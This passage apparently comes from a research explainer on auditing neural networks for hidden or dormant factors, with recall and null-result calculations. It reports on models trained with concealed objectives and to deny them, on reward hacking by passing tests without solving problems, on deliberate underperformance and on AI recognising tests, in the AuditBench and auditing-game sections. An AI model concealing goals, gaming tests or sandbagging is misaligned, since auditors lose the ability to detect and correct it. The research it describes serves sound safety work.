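ARC has had more success with untrained networks, whose weights are random. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (May 2026) concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks of fully connected layers. Its method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes that distribution's averages, variances and correlations, without running the network. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the computation.

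The new method also did well on rare events, as an auditor looking for dormant factors would need it to. Sampling N inputs is essentially useless for estimating the probability of events much rarer than one in N. With a similar amount of computation, the new method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than one in N to within 30%.

However, an untrained network has not learned any factors. The method works because random weights produce nearly bell-shaped distributions with small, predictable deviations, so it is safe to assume there is no further structure. Training can create structure that breaks this assumption. ARC hopes to follow a network through training and record each new piece of structure as advice for the estimator, but expects this to be much harder.

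Even untrained networks are hard to account for if they have many layers. In 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd ran a contest to estimate the average outputs of such networks by any method. In the first phase, the networks had 32 layers of 256 neurons and about 2.1 million parameters. The best entries tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The organisers switched to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons for the second phase, partly to make formula-based methods more competitive. While that phase was open, the contestant 504aldo described a formula-based entry that ranked about tenth, and 25 ideas that had failed, in *Everything we tried*.

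In *predicting a network without running*, another contestant, jamesrahenry, reviewed the methods that first-phase teams had published. One team tried to save computation by dropping rarely active neurons. Neurons active only once in a thousand inputs had a disproportionate effect on later layers, and dropping slightly too many of them doubled the error. Rarely active parts can therefore matter even for an average, and even in an untrained network.

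### A stronger conjecture that failed

ARC also hoped that mechanistic estimates could always beat sampling by at least a small margin. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, December 2026) reported that this is very likely false. An internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample to a closely related conjecture, and the researchers verified it in Lean. They did find estimators with the hoped-for margin for several particular problems.

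The counterexample does not refute the weaker matching sampling principle, which is still unproved. The researchers describe the counterexample as only a small setback for that principle. The larger loss is practical. ARC had hoped to replace the informal word "mechanistic" with "beats sampling", a formal property that AI systems could search for. Without a formal definition, people have to judge whether an estimate follows from a network's structure.

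### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Researchers disagree about whether full accounts are worth pursuing. Barez and colleagues list six orientations in the field, including "ambitious" interpretability, which aims to understand a network's mechanisms completely, and "pragmatic" interpretability, which aims at useful results on specific tasks. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved from the ambitious approach to the pragmatic one. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) says that the team now tries to solve problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI and measures its progress by experiment.

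Results so far support this choice. The largest trained network that ARC more or less fully understood in January 2026 had 32 parameters, and a language model with 8 billion parameters is 250 million times as large. Many uses don't need a full account. The attribution graph that traced a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin helped researchers find a real step in a large model, although it left out much of the computation. Full accounts also take a lot of work that may lead nowhere. Hilton and colleagues spent about a person-year on their conjecture, which they now consider a strategic mistake.

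Supporters of the ambitious approach can reply that success on a chosen task is no evidence about factors nobody thought to look for. A method could detect every known kind of harmful request and still miss a dormant clause. ARC is particularly concerned that a capable AI system might recognise tests and behave well in them, in which case testing more inputs might never reveal the problem. ARC also argues that researchers have put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex networks, compared with partly understanding enormous ones. Language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so anyone who hopes to understand a language model fully should first be able to understand networks with a few hundred parameters.

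The pragmatic approach is better for finding some of the factors in a large model now, but only something like the ambitious approach could establish that none are missing. The failure to explain a network of 432 parameters strongly suggests that nobody can currently rule out missing factors in a large model, though it is weak evidence that nobody ever will.

ARC wants explanations that an algorithm can use, whereas interpretability usually means making a network understandable to people. It expects the full structure of a network to be too complex for a person to understand, so its explanations may be as large and unreadable as the network itself. The algorithm would use them to answer questions such as how likely a catastrophe is. For the loan model, the algorithm might report that one applicant in 10,000 with sufficient income is refused, without mentioning the postcode or the time of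 day. An auditor who asked about refusals would learn of the harm but would not get a list of factors.

AI systems may make more of this work feasible. Since finding the counterexample, Hilton and colleagues have put more effort into concepts, writing and infrastructure, to prepare for AI systems that are better at technical problems. The 432-parameter challenge should suit such systems because it has a clear numerical target. But some methods beat random sampling just by spreading their test inputs more evenly, without explaining how the network works. A person would still have to check whether a winning method explained the network.

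## How many known factors the methods find, and what a null result means

Nobody can yet show that they have found every factor a large model uses, but researchers can measure how often a method misses one. They train a model to use a factor they choose, then check whether a person or program that hasn't been told the factor can find it. The share of planted factors found is the method's *recall*. An auditor who finds nothing can use recall to estimate how likely it is that the method missed a factor.

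### Hospital tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal a cue that the user does not suspect. They trained image classifiers to judge bone age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and name dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images for one class, such as X-rays of children before puberty. They then added the same cue to images of other classes, and counted a model as relying on the cue if its label switched to the cue's class more than 85% of the time. Models that switched less than 10% of the time for every cue served as normal models.

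When a picture contained the tag, saliency maps of the models that relied on it highlighted it, but maps of normal models often did too. The researchers scored each map by its similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag, where 1 is a perfect match. On hand X-rays, four attribution methods scored 0.65–0.81 for models that used the tag and 0.46–0.61 for models that ignored it. On dog breeds, plain gradients scored 0.71 for models that used the tag and 0.76 for models that didn't.

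An auditor who doesn't know about the tag may also look only at pictures without one, where a saliency map has no tag to highlight. The case of the daytime loan applicant is similar, because the explanation attributed none of the decision to the time of day. The blurred background was hard to detect even in pictures that contained it.

The researchers also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some saw only its predictions. Others also saw saliency maps from SmoothGrad, TCAV scores for how much a class depends on concepts that someone supplies, or a list of the training pictures that most affected an output, found with influence functions. Half the groups received a warning about possible false cues. The table gives the median ratings.

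| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Model using a cue, no warning | Model using a cue, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations made people less enthusiastic about the faulty model but did not lead them to reject it. Only people with both a warning and TCAV rejected it. TCAV can test for a cue only if someone has already listed it as a concept. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown cues.

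### A model with 47 hidden biases

In 2025, Marks and colleagues turned this kind of test into an *auditing game*, in which teams compete to find out what is wrong with a language model. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the model acquired its hidden objective in two steps. It was first trained on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The biases ranged from favoring chocolate in recipes to penalizing advice to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of them and to conceal this.

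Three of the four teams discovered the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that success in earlier audits of this model depended crucially on access to its training data. Automated auditors could succeed with an SAE trained on text that included the invented documents, but failed with one trained on other text. The SAE may therefore have worked partly as an elaborate way to search for those documents.

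In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published a new version of the audit with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor, which they chose because it had no information about the original game. The auditor could talk to the audited model and, depending on the run, also use an SAE, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) or a search of the training data. Neither autoencoder was trained on the invented documents, but the NLA started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained some information about them.

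A run succeeded if the auditor established that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented flaws in reward models. Auditors with an NLA could do this without the training data, which auditors using earlier tools had not done reliably. The NLA also helped auditors who could search all the training data. SAEs did not reliably help in any version of the test. They had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias in general.

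More data could also make the audit harder. Auditors who could search only the early training text did better than those who could search all of it, because the second group looked mostly in the later data, where the invented study did not appear. With only the early text, a simple search worked well and adding the NLA did not improve the results.

The researchers adjusted the marking scheme to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, which suits NLAs. However, they checked the scheme against 22 reports that two of them had marked by hand.

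The NLA did not significantly increase the number of separate habits that auditors found. This result is less prominent, but it matters more to an auditor who wants to know every factor. Someone who discovers the root cause knows to look for more biases of the same kind and may be able to fix the training, but does not yet have a list of all 47 biases.

### Fifty-six models with one secret each

A single model can't show how recall varies, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Each model learned its behaviour from either sample conversations or invented documents describing it. The researchers then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the models not to confess.

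An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any guess was right. The table gives the success rates for selected tools.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
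| Prompts that make the model write the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Opening words that the model must continue, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Replies steered towards honesty by changing the activations | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate on the easiest models from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by more than three percentage points. The average over all tools was 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest.

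These averages don't reflect how valuable a tool that rarely helps can be for a particular factor. One behaviour, a bias against AI regulation, came up in one of 16 runs with ordinary chat, eight with an SAE and 14 with an activation oracle.

Another behaviour depended on a rare condition, like the PT clause. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this through ordinary chat, and tools that used activations didn't help. When another tool made the model write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked for Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. The training had made the rare condition easy to elicit, which may not be true of a factor that arises by accident.

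Success also depends on how the auditor uses the evidence. One model wrote code that passed specific tests without solving the problem. An SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the auditing agents asked general coding questions and missed the behaviour.

### Rules with ten possible inputs

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to make yes/no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each model's planted rule, much like the loan model's, used one to four of those pieces. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output of one interpretability tool, then predicted the model's other decisions.

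The researchers also trained some models to state their true rule and some to state a false rule based on other inputs, and gave others no training in explanation. When the stated rule was true, asking the model for it worked at least as well as any tool for examining its internals. When the stated rule was false or missing, gradient-based attributions raised accuracy by three to five percentage points. SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

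Zhong and colleagues suggest that gradients respond to the inputs that drive a decision, whereas the other tools respond mainly to which inputs are present and to their values. The result is encouraging for gradients, but the test did not include dormant factors, because the rules split each input roughly in half and so every branch of a rule applied to a sizeable share of cases.

### What "we found nothing" is worth

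Suppose 10% of models of some kind have a hidden factor, and an audit finds it 60% of the time, with no false alarms. Of 1,000 such models, 100 have a hidden factor. The audit finds 60 of these and misses 40. It also finds nothing in the 900 models without one. That makes 940 null results, of which 40 are wrong. A null result therefore lowers the chance that a model has a hidden factor from 10% to 40/940, or about 4%.

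In general, let p be the chance of a hidden factor before the audit, r the recall, and f the false-alarm rate, which is the share of models without a hidden factor in which the audit reports one. Then

chance that a factor remains = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

The table applies this with no false alarms. Apart from the 60% in the example, the recall figures are rounded from AuditBench.

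| Recall | Chance remaining, if 10% before | Chance remaining, if 50% before |
|---|---|---|
| 22% (average on the hardest type of model) | 8.0% | 43.8% |
| 36% (ordinary chat) | 6.6% | 39.0% |
| 60% (the example) | 4.3% | 28.6% |
| 87% (best tool on the easiest type of model) | 1.4% | 11.5% |

The starting chance matters as much as the recall. Planted-factor experiments cannot provide it, so researchers have to estimate it from other evidence, such as how often similar models have turned out to have such factors.

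False alarms make a null result less informative. With 60% recall and a false-alarm rate of 30%, the remaining chance in the example rises from 4.3% to 6.0%. If the false-alarm rate is also 60%, the remaining chance is 10%, the same as before the audit. AuditBench cannot measure the false-alarm rate, because its agent always makes ten guesses and so never reports that it found nothing. A benchmark for null results would have to include models with no planted factor and let the auditor report that it found nothing.

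Repeating an audit helps only if the runs fail for different reasons. If each run had an independent 60% chance of finding the factor, ten runs would all miss it about once in 10,000 tries. But an average recall of 60% could also mean that the method always finds six kinds of factor in ten and never finds the other four, in which case ten null results would be no stronger evidence than one. AuditBench's results fall between these two cases. With ordinary chat, the agent found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. With summaries of automated tests, it found the concern for animal welfare in 37 runs and the tendency to defer in 41. Combining different methods should therefore help more than repeating one.

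Recall also matters when an audit does find something. If a method finds 60% of a model's factors and has found six, the model probably has about four more.

### Whether planted factors resemble natural ones

All these calculations assume that a method finds natural factors about as often as planted ones. Recall varies widely even between models with the same planted factor. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small language models three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

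An activation oracle identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average in models trained in these ways. The rate was 16.3% in models that had learned the quirk by imitating another model's answers, and 10.8% when the researchers worked it into the model's normal training data, which is closer to how a natural quirk might arise. If we treat these rates as recall and assume no false alarms, a null result lowers the chance that a model has the quirk from 10% to 6.1%, 8.5% or 9.0%, respectively.

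The tools usually worked best when they could compare the model with the original, which lacked the quirk. An auditor of a real model may not have the original. Szablewski and colleagues used models with only about a billion parameters, so their exact figures may not hold for larger models. The figures are still a strong reason not to quote a single recall figure for a method.

Planted factors could also be harder to find than natural ones. The AuditBench models were trained to deny their behaviours, whereas a model with an accidental bias may not have been. Planting a factor through training can also damage a model's ability to talk. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that the released Pando models had lost some of their general chat ability, and that one gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision.

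To see whether more natural models are easier or harder to audit, researchers planted biases about patients' gender, age or race in language models that answer medical questions, then audited 163 of these models. Auditors found racial biases most often and age biases least often. Among models with a racial bias, those that had kept more medical knowledge revealed more words related to the bias when a tool read their activations. Among models with a gender bias, those that had kept more of their chat quality revealed fewer. Making planted models more realistic therefore doesn't consistently raise or lower recall.

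Without tools for reading activations, auditors did much better when the model's written reasoning mentioned the bias (a correlation of 0.79). They also began with ten answers in which the bias was present, so they didn't have to find an input that activates it, which is the hardest part of looking for a dormant factor. An auditor who has to find the PT clause by running 1,000 random loan applications finds it 9.5% of the time. If the auditor first thought there was a 10% chance that the clause existed, a null result lowers that only to 9.1%.

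Karvonen and colleagues say it is unclear whether tools that succeed on planted behaviours also succeed on natural ones. None of the tools they tested improved predictions about ordinary behaviour, which is a reason for caution. The table's recall figures are therefore best treated as examples, and an auditor should calculate the remaining chance for a range of recall values.

### Factors that someone has hidden on purpose

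A developer or a model may also try to avoid detection during an audit. The AuditBench results for models trained more strongly not to confess give some idea of the effect. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 auditing game in which access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some factors can be deliberately hidden so that no efficient test detects them. An audit is no more likely to raise an alarm when such a factor is present than when it is absent, so by the formula above, a null result leaves the starting chance unchanged.

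### How to word a claim of absence

Barez and colleagues advise researchers to state what share of a model's behaviour, features or computations they examined, which tools they used and what those tools cannot do. The claim should cover only that share. In their example, researchers who looked for a deception circuit should report that they found none among the parts with the top 10% of attribution scores, not that no such circuit exists. Barez and colleagues also recommend behavioural tests, adversarial tests and, where possible, formal proofs.

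This would make null results easier to judge, but the share of a model examined is not the same as recall, the share of factors found. Researchers who examine the tenth of a model's parts with the largest average effects might find far more than a tenth of the factors that matter every day and none of the dormant ones, whose average effects are small. Researchers should therefore also report how they chose what to examine and, if possible, how often the same procedure found planted factors of a similar kind.

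Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report finding "little evidence" of hidden codes in their NLA descriptions. They list the rewordings they used to look for such codes, so readers can tell that the test would have missed a code that survives paraphrasing and translation.

Suppose an auditor of the loan model compares 30,000 random applications from last year with the rule "approve if income is sufficient" and finds no exceptions. It would still be false to say that the decision depends only on income, because the rule fails for about one application in 20,000. The auditor could instead write: "We found no exceptions in 30,000 random applications from last year. We are 95% confident that the rule is wrong for at most about one in 10,000 applications like these." That would be true, and the lender would know that rare exceptions could still exist.
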